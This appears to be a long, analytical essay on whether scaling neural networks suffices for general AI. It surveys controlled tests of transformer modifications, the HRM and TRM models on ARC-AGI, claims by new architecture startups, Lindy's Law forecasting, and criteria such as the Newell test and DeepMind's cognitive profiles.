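The best-known case for a single idea is Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In it, Sutton reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field had tried to build in human knowledge, which helped at first, but "general methods that leverage computation", namely search and learning, eventually worked better. He thought this pattern would continue because he expected computation to keep getting cheaper.

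The scaling hypothesis goes further. The writer Gwern Branwen set out a strong version in 2020, shortly after GPT-3. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they can simply train bigger networks on more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything. For example, a model can predict many words from grammar alone. But to predict the figure after "the sum of 348 and 275 is", it must have either seen that sum or learned to add. As the easy gains run out, the model can only reduce its prediction error further by learning things like addition.

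Developments over the next few years supported this view. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were recognisably the same kind of machine, and were far more general than anything Branwen's critics had built by hand. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, found that training methods, including the transformer, had improved quickly, but that the growth in computation had contributed even more to performance.

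People who build these systems tend to describe a longer list of ingredients, and most of their work is choosing how to use the computation. Raschka divides the work into pretraining, which gives a model its knowledge; later training, which lets it get at that knowledge; and the harness, a surrounding program of tools that lets it apply the knowledge to a job. Microsoft AI (2026), reporting on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, describes a "simple scaling approach" to pretraining, but the approach consists of repeated, tested improvements to the architecture and the data.

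Whether scaling up neural networks was one idea depends on how specific the idea has to be. "Predict the next word with a big enough network" is specific, but it is wrong as a full account of the models of 2026, because o3 differs so much from GPT-4o at the same loss. "Adjust the weights of a large network to reduce some error, using as much computation as possible" covers every step since 2012, but it doesn't specify the error, the data or the architecture, which the field spent those fourteen years working out. This broader idea has the same weakness as "Reward is enough", though it came with far better results.

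Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clean example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's argument after scaling

In his 2002 attack on physics envy, Yudkowsky assumed that a mind needs many interdependent parts and that its builders would have to design them. The results of scaling neural networks have very different implications for these two assumptions.

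Trained networks contain interdependent parts. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described an example, which they called an induction head. When a text that has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" reaches "Mrs" again, the network should predict "Okafor". One attention unit attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A second unit, in a later layer, finds the position whose record matches the current word and copies the word there. Neither unit can do this without the other, and networks with only one layer never learn the mechanism. In larger networks the pair forms quite suddenly, early in training, without anyone having designed it.

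The learning rule is simple but its product is very complicated, and Yudkowsky's argument is about the product. He was right that a mind isn't simple, and Sutton agreed, writing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But Yudkowsky was wrong to suppose that people would have to work out the parts themselves. His comparison with the atoms of a bicycle also fails, because once engineers knew that prediction produces useful parts, they knew quite precisely what to try next.

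He could reasonably reply that the training text was written by people whose minds already had that machinery, so the complexity may have come from them rather than from the learning rule. Nobody has trained a comparably general system without human data, and the reply can't be dismissed until somebody does.

### Unification as a scientific value

By 2022 the transformer had spread from translation to images, speech and protein structure, and researchers were celebrating the unification of their field. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argued that the reasons for valuing unification in physics or biology mostly do not apply to this case.

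In physics, different phenomena often turn out to consist of the same particles and forces. The parallel claim would be that artificial networks and brains work alike. Fishman and Hancox-Li compared artificial networks with six requirements for a brain-like network that the psychologist Randall O'Reilly had listed in 1998. The networks of that time met two, and Fishman and Hancox-Li found little change since. Hardly anyone uses a more realistic kind of artificial neuron, even though adopting it would often mean changing only one line of code. Engineers had kept whatever worked, and the transformer had no biological inspiration.

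Unification can also explain things, as the kinetic theory of gases does when it accounts for several separate gas laws at once. A transformer that both translates and labels photographs may use the same mechanisms for both tasks, or it may effectively be several different models combined in one network. In the second case, someone who learned how it translates would learn nothing from that about how it labels photographs. Adams and colleagues had worried about a "big switch statement" in AGI designs, and a large enough network could contain something like one even though nobody wrote it.

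They accepted that shared tools are a real benefit, since a technique invented for language can now help with images within weeks, but they weighed this against the harm of neglecting other approaches. Software, hardware and researchers' intuitions all suit the current approach, so each year it becomes easier to continue with it and harder to try something different. Some of the transformer's apparent superiority also came from engineering improvements that were not specific to it. When researchers applied the same improvements to older image networks, those networks became competitive with transformers on large sets of photographs.

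The argument about explanation has held up better than the doubts about results. A method that produces working software and proofs of famous conjectures needs less philosophical support than one that gets the top score on a benchmark. Fishman and Hancox-Li also wrote that the only way to find out whether a neglected approach is better is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it. By that standard, the inventor of any failed architecture could blame a lack of resources. Scaling laws weaken this excuse, because the inventor can train a few small models and show that their loss falls faster than the transformer's for the same amount of computation.

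## Controlled tests of architectures proposed to replace the transformer, 2021 to 2026

Researchers were already running comparisons like this by 2021. In less than four years they had published dozens of changes to the transformer and reported improvements from nearly all of them, but the most widely used language models contained few of these changes. Either the original design was close to perfect, or the improvements disappeared when other researchers tried them.

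### Forty improvements in one codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in a single Google codebase and compared each with an ordinary transformer of 223 million weights. They kept the training text and settings the same, and gave each variant roughly as many weights as the ordinary model or about as much computation. They tested the models on predicting held-out text, understanding and summarising English, answering factual questions and translating into German.

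Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Some that helped were minor, such as a better formula inside the network that processes each word separately. Others added weights or took longer to run, including one that was almost 40% slower. Several of the other helpful changes had been invented in the codebase the team was using, which suggests that their success depended on details of that code that other programs don't share. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was right.

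A new design may need its own settings, so the team tested this with the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary transformer after the same amount of training. They tried 25 other configurations, and none closed the gap. That was a fair effort, though tiny compared with the years people had spent tuning the ordinary transformer.

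### Rankings that change with size

Testing at only one model size can also be misleading, because the best architecture at that size may not be the best at others. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The table gives scores for three of the ten on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. An automated search designed the Evolved Transformer, and the Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation.

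| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| 60 to 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| about 220 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| 0.7 to 1 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| 2.2 to 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | not tested |

Of the ten architectures, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it often wasn't the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer did slightly better at 79 million weights but worse at every larger size. The Performer hardly improved with size.

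This is a good reason to judge a new architecture by its slope, but the same experiment shows a problem with measuring the slope in prediction loss alone. Two architectures can have the same loss and differ in ability. A Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, reached a loss of 1.61 with 2.9 billion weights, and the ordinary transformer reached the same loss with 738 million. On SuperGLUE, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the ordinary one scored 78.3.

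These results were for models from 2021 and 2022, most of them far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison with 19 newer modifications, using models with 1.2 billion weights. (Their count of 20 includes the unmodified transformer.) They first trained the unmodified transformer three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Its average score on 12 tests ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%.

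Six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. But 19 useless modifications would produce about one false positive at that level, so Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter limit of 0.05/19, or about 0.26%. Two modifications met it. One, HybridNorm, broke down in training on all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, which sets weak attention shares to exactly zero, raised the average by 0.9 percentage points. That gain isn't quite secure, because when the team compared three Softpick runs with three ordinary runs, the probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.53%, which would miss the stricter limit.

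They also found a more extreme mismatch between loss and test scores. Replacing the softmax step in attention with a different function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Most of those modifications changed one part of a transformer and were meant to improve it modestly. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, announced a much more ambitious model, usually called HRM. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have too few layers for long computations, and that writing out their reasoning in words is "a crutch". HRM reasons internally and outputs only the answer.

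It has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast one, meant for detail. To solve a puzzle, it does the following:

1. It converts the puzzle into numbers and gives each module a fixed starting state.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
4. Both modules repeat steps 2 and 3, and HRM turns the slow module's state into a draft answer.
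5. HRM runs steps 2 to 4 again from the states it has reached, for up to 16 rounds. During training, a learned score can stop it earlier.

Each update passes through four layers, so 16 rounds of six updates amount to 384 layers, although HRM has only 27 million weights. The training procedure compares HRM's draft with the correct answer and adjusts the weights after every round. Both modules consist of transformer layers, so HRM is more a new way of looping a transformer than a replacement for one.

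Wang and colleagues trained HRM from scratch on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It scored 40.3% on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. The paper's summary calls HRM's performance on Sudokus and mazes "nearly perfect" with 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect Sudoku results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. The summary also describes HRM as a potentially transformative step toward "general-purpose reasoning systems".

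The explanation drew on neuroscience. Higher regions of the brain work more slowly than lower ones and guide them, and signals go back and forth between them. Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the cortex of mice, using a number called the participation ratio. It measures how many independent ways a group of cells or units varies:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Three equal directions give a ratio of 3, while variations of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4. In HRM the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. Higher regions of the mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. An untrained HRM had no such difference, so it arose from learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was only a correlation. It is weak evidence that HRM reasons as a brain does, since very different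 systems could share one ratio.

### What ARC Prize found inside it

After discussions of HRM on social media drew more than 4 million views, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, tested the model and described the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, nine points below the 41% ARC Prize gives for the public ones. However, the two sets aren't equally difficult, and an overfitted model would probably have scored 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%. ARC Prize called the 32% score impressive for such a small model but did not count the 2% score as meaningful progress.

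Its researchers then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Training with one round instead of eight | About half the score |
| Training only on the puzzles in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

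The two modules, which gave HRM its name and its link to the brain, contributed little. The gap of about 5 points may exaggerate their value, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the benefit came from repeated refinement, particularly during training. When tested with a single round, a model trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than a model trained without refinement. Wang and colleagues had missed this because their comparison added the modules and the variable number of rounds at the same time.

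Repeated refinement wasn't new either. ARC Prize pointed out that the Universal Transformer already had a similar loop and a way of deciding when to stop. That design had lost to the ordinary transformer in Narang's language tests, but repeated refinement later worked well on small grids.

The most serious limit on HRM's generality is that it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training, whereas a person can read an unfamiliar puzzle and start on it at once. During training, HRM learns a separate code for each puzzle. When it answers, it gets only that code and the new grid, not the example pairs. ARC Prize therefore had to train and test it in a single run, which took more than nine hours. Training on the test puzzles isn't cheating, because the training doesn't include the answers to the test grids.

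### Smaller models and other routes to the same scores

A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept HRM's loop but dropped its brain analogy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as working notes, so no hierarchy is needed. This interpretation might also explain the comparison with mice, because a state that holds the answers to many different puzzles would vary in many ways.

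TRM, which has about 7 million weights, scored 44.6% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau also published the ablations that the HRM paper had lacked, using the hard Sudokus.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Best version | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With attention | 74.7% |
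| Learning only from the last two updates | 56.5% |

The last row accounts for nearly all of TRM's advantage over HRM, which solved 55%. To save memory, HRM's training traced errors back through only the last two of the six updates in a round. Wang and colleagues justified this with a theorem that applies when the states have settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that they usually hadn't. TRM's training traces errors through a whole cycle of updates. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found a related problem, that HRM tends to stay at the first stable state it reaches, even when that state is a wrong answer.

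The version that did best on Sudoku has no attention. It scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on mazes, where the version with attention scored 85.3%. The designer had to choose the architecture to suit the puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau said that no theory yet explains why repetition helps so much more than a bigger network, but suspected that small networks are less likely to memorise scarce data.

TRM won the top paper award in the 2025 competition, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a growing family of such models. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) changes the layers inside the loop. But in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues considered it unclear how much of TRM's performance came from its architecture. Two later results give reasons for doubt.

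In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reports training a small, ordinary transformer on the same kind of data, again with a learned code for each puzzle. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, it scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, almost exactly matching TRM. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They call it a proof of concept and say the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI. A looped network, an ordinary one and a symbolic search all score in this range, so the scores don't favour any one mechanism as an account of intelligence.

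By December 2026, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The top score was 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used an open language model with 176 billion weights to write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Small looped models arguably still learn a lot from very little data, but a large language model with the right tools did far better on the benchmark that made the small models famous.

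### Three more announcements

Pathway announced the model BDH-CQ in August 2026. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience and that reasoning in words isn't the best way to reason. When the interviewer questioned the company's slogan, "Intelligence with no ceiling", she replied that a company needs something to pursue. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that the researchers see the model as the start of a "post-transformer" era.

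Pathway's BDH-CQ has 150 million weights. It scored 29.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at $0.0007 per puzzle, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*. ChatGPT scored higher at a higher price, according to the same article. BDH-CQ scored lower than TRM, but it learns a rule from the examples it is shown, which is closer to what a person does. *BDH-CQ* (2026), Pathway's paper, states that the tested system also transforms the inputs, builds several candidate answers and ranks them. Much of HRM's score came from similar steps. The result is weak evidence about Pathway's architecture until somebody tests an ordinary transformer in the same system.

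TypeSafe AI released its model Jev in early access in September 2026, after two years of secret work. Its chief executive presented the model in a talk called "I made ChatGPT, now I'm building what's next". According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev answers questions about a company's data by choosing from a list or giving a score. In TypeSafe's example, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is entitled to one. This could be very useful to programmers, but the job is much narrower than ChatGPT's.

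Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). Fortune (2025) reported that he promised "the next big revolution in AI", meaning systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Investors gave the company $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September 2026 one of its vice-presidents said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

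| Company | What it said about general intelligence | What it showed | Scale | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapient | A step toward general-purpose reasoning | 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 27 million weights | ARC Prize, which measured 32% on hidden puzzles |
| Pathway | "Intelligence with no ceiling" | 29.5% on the original ARC-AGI | 150 million weights | Pathway |
| TypeSafe AI | Its model is what comes after ChatGPT | Choices and scores for business software | Early access for developers | TypeSafe AI |
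| AMI | "The next big revolution in AI" | Research papers | $1.03 billion in funding | No product to test by September 2026 |

The amount of outside testing is unrelated to the size of the claim or the investment. Sapient does best in the table because it published its code and let other people examine the model's parts, even though the test showed that most of the model's performance did not come from its main idea.

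### LeCun's case for a new architecture

LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He accepts that they are very useful for text and code. He objects that they have no structured understanding of the physical world, according to the summary in SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026).

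AMI's website, quoted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), gives a more technical reason. Predicting the next item works very well for text, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable. Suppose a network has to predict every pixel in a video of a windy street. The exact position of each leaf is unpredictable, so if training penalises squared errors, the network does best by predicting the average of all the possibilities, which is a green blur. AMI wants to train a network to predict an abstract description that includes the oncoming car and omits the leaves. This training needs a safeguard to stop the network from producing the same description whatever the video shows, because a constant description is the easiest to predict.

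This is a sensible argument about what a network should predict, but it doesn't really count against the transformer, because LeCun's group at Meta built its own models of this kind, known as JEPA, out of transformers. The claim that generating raw images doesn't work well also looks weaker than it did. In September 2026 World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released a transformer that generates up to a minute of video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model keeps improving with more computation. But convincing video doesn't prove that a robot could plan with the model, and LeCun cares most about planning.

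LeCun's own approach has not yet passed that test either. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes research from his circle in May 2026 that supports the training target in theory but finds that current models are brittle. Language models have since proved famous conjectures and written large programs, so "dead end" is a poor description of their progress in reasoning, though it may prove right about robots.

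### How soon a new architecture might arrive

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI. Many people who agree with LeCun conclude that it must be. Alexander relied on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally important advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He dated deep learning to 2010 and gave a 25% chance of an equally big advance within five years.

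The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The chance of the next one arriving within x years is x/(x + t), where t is the number of years since the last one. For the transformer, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%, so his arithmetic is right. But the answer depends heavily on which breakthrough on his list t is counted from.

| Last breakthrough | Years since | 25% chance of an equal one within |
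|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months |
| Long chains of reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months |

A forecaster must first decide how big an advance AGI needs, and can't work that out from the time since the last one. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and other sceptics usually say the field went wrong at those points. That choice is reasonable in an argument with them, but someone who thinks the whole approach has been wrong since the 1960s would estimate a much longer wait.

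The rule's past record can't support it either. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. In 1977 the rule would have given even odds of a breakthrough by 1987, which was 23 years too early. In 2005 it would have given even odds by 2043, but the breakthrough came in five years. A forecaster who applied the rule every year would have guessed too short a wait in the first half of the gap and too long a wait in the second. This happens with every gap, whatever causes breakthroughs, so the rule looks right on average but provides no evidence about the next breakthrough.

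We could instead assume that major breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Counting the perceptron in 1958 and the first three rows of the table, the average gap is about 20 years, which gives a 14% chance of another breakthrough within three years and 22% within five. These figures are lower than Alexander's, though they rest on only three gaps. He regards Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, but a steady rate would imply a longer wait, so that bound isn't guaranteed. His broader point still holds, because even a 14% chance is far too high to ignore.

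To get from a breakthrough to AGI, he also has to assume that the next major advance will be the one that AGI was missing. If the chance of that is only half, the 25% becomes 12.5%. He assumes too that labs could scale up a new design quickly because they already have the computers. But Tay's rankings changed with size, and HybridNorm went from a statistically significant success to a complete failure when Zhao and colleagues scaled it up by less than a factor of three. Even with the computers, a lab might need years to find out which parts of a promising design to change.

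Alexander's last argument, which doesn't depend on dates, is that labs have little reason to risk a new architecture while language models keep improving, but will try the many proposals already available if progress stops. This is more persuasive than the calculation, because it fits how the labs have behaved and because the proposals exist. The design that eventually takes over could already be in print, perhaps for a narrow use, as the transformer was when it first appeared as a better way to translate German. The time since 2017 may therefore be the wrong thing to measure.

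## How much a demonstration should count in judging a proposed architecture

Even if the design that replaces the transformer has already been published, someone still has to pick it out from many other proposals, most of which also come with a demonstration. An impressive demonstration can be poor evidence, because a design can solve a puzzle for reasons unrelated to its main idea. A demonstration should count according to how much more likely its result is if the architecture is right than if it is wrong. Here, "right" means that the architecture would perform well across the broad range of tasks people can handle, given enough computation and data.

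### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have proposed 10,000 architectures and 100 of them are right, so before any test, a new one has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Its inventors show it solving some small puzzles. Right architectures pass this test 90% of the time, but wrong ones pass it 60% of the time, because small puzzles can also be solved by exhaustive search, hand-written rules and many kinds of neural network.

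The inventors then announce the score they expect their design to reach on tasks chosen by outsiders when it gets a thousand times more computation. They also predict that it will beat a transformer trained with the same computation. They run it and both predictions come true, which happens for 50% of right architectures and 2% of wrong ones.

| Architectures | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
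|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Those that solve the puzzles | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% |
| Those that also make a successful forecast | 45 | 119 | 27% |

The forecast raises the estimate much more than the puzzles do, which barely change it. Each result multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two percentages, which is 90/60, or 1.5, for the puzzles and 50/2, or 25, for the forecast. The odds start at 1:99, rise to 1.5:99 after the puzzles, and reach 37.5:99, or about 27%, after the forecast.

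The calculation assumes that, among both the right architectures and the wrong ones, those that solve the puzzles are just as likely as the rest to make a successful forecast. This could easily be false. If every design that can make the forecast can also solve the puzzles, solving the puzzles adds no evidence, and the final figure is 50 out of 248, or 20%.

The assumption matters even more when inventors show a program solving several similar puzzles. Ten independent demonstrations with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance from 1% to 37%. But a program that solves one puzzle because the grid is small will solve the others for the same reason, so the ten together may provide little more evidence than one.

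Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. Suppose a right architecture fails any given puzzle 10% of the time and a wrong one fails 40% of the time. If a team tries five unrelated puzzles and shows only one that worked, the demonstration is almost no evidence that the architecture is right, because a wrong one would solve at least one of the five 99% of the time. Reporting a failure on a single puzzle would be more informative, since it would cut the chance that the architecture is right from 1% to 0.25%.

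In a real case, someone has to estimate these percentages. The percentage for wrong designs is usually harder to estimate, because very different designs can get the same result. For example, the Tiny Recursive Model and an ordinary small transformer scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-1. The 2% figure also depends on the forecast being demanding. Many teams can now predict a model's loss from smaller runs, so a correct prediction of loss alone would have a much lower ratio.

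### The Newell test

Published criteria for judging whole architectures might make such estimates less arbitrary. Allen Newell twice listed 13 requirements for a theory of the human mind, in 1980 and 1990. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University condensed his lists into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell test. Nine concern what a mind can do, including behaving flexibly, keeping up with events, using language and learning. The other three concern whether the design could develop in a child, arise through evolution and run on a brain.

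Anderson and Lebiere attached a question to each criterion. For speed, they asked whether a theory's timing assumptions allow responses as fast as people's. They then graded the neural network models of the time and their own theory, ACT-R, in which if-then rules fire one at a time and draw on a memory of facts. ACT-R did best on speed because it specifies how long every step takes. It implies, for example, that people need at least a tenth of a second to press a button in response to something they see. They admitted that they had no satisfactory measure for development or evolution.

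Anderson and Lebiere at first gave ACT-R letter grades. When reviewers persuaded them to include a rival, they thought it wrong to grade their own theory against it, so they ranked each theory's results only against its own other results. Every theory got one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". These grades help developers decide where to work next, as intended, but an excellent theory and a useless one would get the same set of them.

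People have since used Newell's criteria as a pass-or-fail test, with contradictory results. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, adapted Meta's language model Llama to predict what people chose in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of held-out participants better than specialised models in all but one of the experiments they compared. They also claimed that it was the first model to satisfy most of the criteria. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, judged that the finished model met only three of the 12: using a lot of knowledge, coping with the unexpected (which they found hard to judge) and using language.

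Much of the disagreement is about whether to grade the architecture or the trained model. The Llama architecture that Centaur uses can learn almost anything during training, but Centaur's weights stay fixed afterwards, so Orr and colleagues gave the architecture a yes for learning but not the finished model. Both sides had a stake in the result, because Centaur's developers graded their own model and the critics included Lebiere, who had helped to develop both the test and a competing theory.

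Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test rewards a theory for covering many areas when it should check whether the theory excludes false predictions. This is the most important criticism, because a theory that fits every possible result gains no support from fitting the actual one. Orr and colleagues make a similar complaint about Centaur. They write that no serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could reproduce data that showed this.

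They are right about Centaur's training method, which could fit almost any regular pattern. The finished model is more restricted. In a study of economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial player with only 35%. So Centaur does exclude some behaviour, but it learned to do so from the data, and its architecture alone excludes very little.

The list of 12 also lacks criteria for social abilities and for whether anything "truly matters" to the system, according to *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023).

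### Rosenbloom's comparison

Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's developers, used broader criteria. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, compares cognitive theories such as Soar and ACT-R with generative ones, mainly large language models. He judges them on five qualities:

- *Fidelity* is how accurately a theory matches what it is about.
- *Lawfulness* is how far it consists of coherent, general principles.
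- *Usability* depends on whether it is complete, clear and practical to run.
- *Beauty* combines clarity with explaining a lot from a little.
- *Comprehensiveness* is whether it covers everything a mind does.

He applies each one twice, first to the bare architecture and then to the full system with its knowledge, and the answers often reverse. A few equations describe a transformer, but a trained language model contains billions of numbers that nobody can read as laws. Soar has more kinds of memory and learning than a transformer, but a single language model handles far more kinds of problems than any single Soar system.

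When judging a new proposal, it is most useful to separate what the architecture contributes from what the system's absorbed knowledge contributes. A demonstration tests both together, but the system's inventors usually credit the architecture. Centaur's success, for instance, owes a lot to the text Meta had already used to train Llama, the model Centaur is built on.

The scores are one expert's judgements, given in words rather than numbers, with no rule for weighing one quality against another. They also apply to two large families of designs, so they can't be used to rank two new proposals within the same family. Some are already out of date. Rosenbloom wrote that generative architectures had only limited forms of reflective reasoning, but a year later language models trained to reason were proving famous conjectures.

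Beauty is the hardest of the five to defend as evidence. Rosenbloom mentions the free energy principle and "Reward is enough" as ideas that aim to explain much with little, but both left most of the design work to builders. He is more persuasive on why nobody has developed a useful benchmark for progress with cognitive architectures. Each design is incomplete in its own way, so a common test would mostly measure which parts its developers had built so far. Goertzel had argued on related grounds that intermediate tests are misleading.

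### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure finished systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and control of one's own actions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

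1. Testers give the system many held-out tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party audits the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of those people the system beats.

The result is a profile with a score for each faculty, since an average can hide a weakness. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, for an average of 57.5%. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is clearly weak in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to such tasks.

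This is the best of the three schemes for deciding how general a system is, because its tasks are secret and it compares systems with people. But it deliberately measures what a system can do and ignores how. It also tests the whole system, including its tools, so a model that looks up a date on the internet may get credit for memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that good tests of learning, attention and social cognition were still largely missing.

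The framework is much less useful for judging a small prototype. A new architecture with a few million weights would score near the bottom in all ten faculties, whether or not it would do well with more computation. Testing it again after further training would help. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues criticize most tests for measuring performance at a single moment. They argue that a system meant to adapt should also be judged on how fast it learns, what it retains and what it can transfer to new tasks.

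| Criteria | What they score | Who scores | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell test | 12 requirements for a theory of the human mind | Usually the theory's supporters or rivals | Whether the theory excludes false predictions |
| Rosenbloom's comparison | Five qualities of architectures and of full systems | One expert | Numbers, and differences between individual designs |
| DeepMind's framework | Ten faculties of a finished system, relative to people | Testers, with an outside audit | The mechanism, and the promise of small prototypes |

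None of the three estimates how often a wrong architecture would get the same score, so they can't replace the calculation.

### What past failures can't tell us

The calculation also needs a starting figure, and the obvious source is the record of earlier announcements. Most of them failed, which is a good reason to start low, but it is harder to say how low because the record is far from a fair sample.

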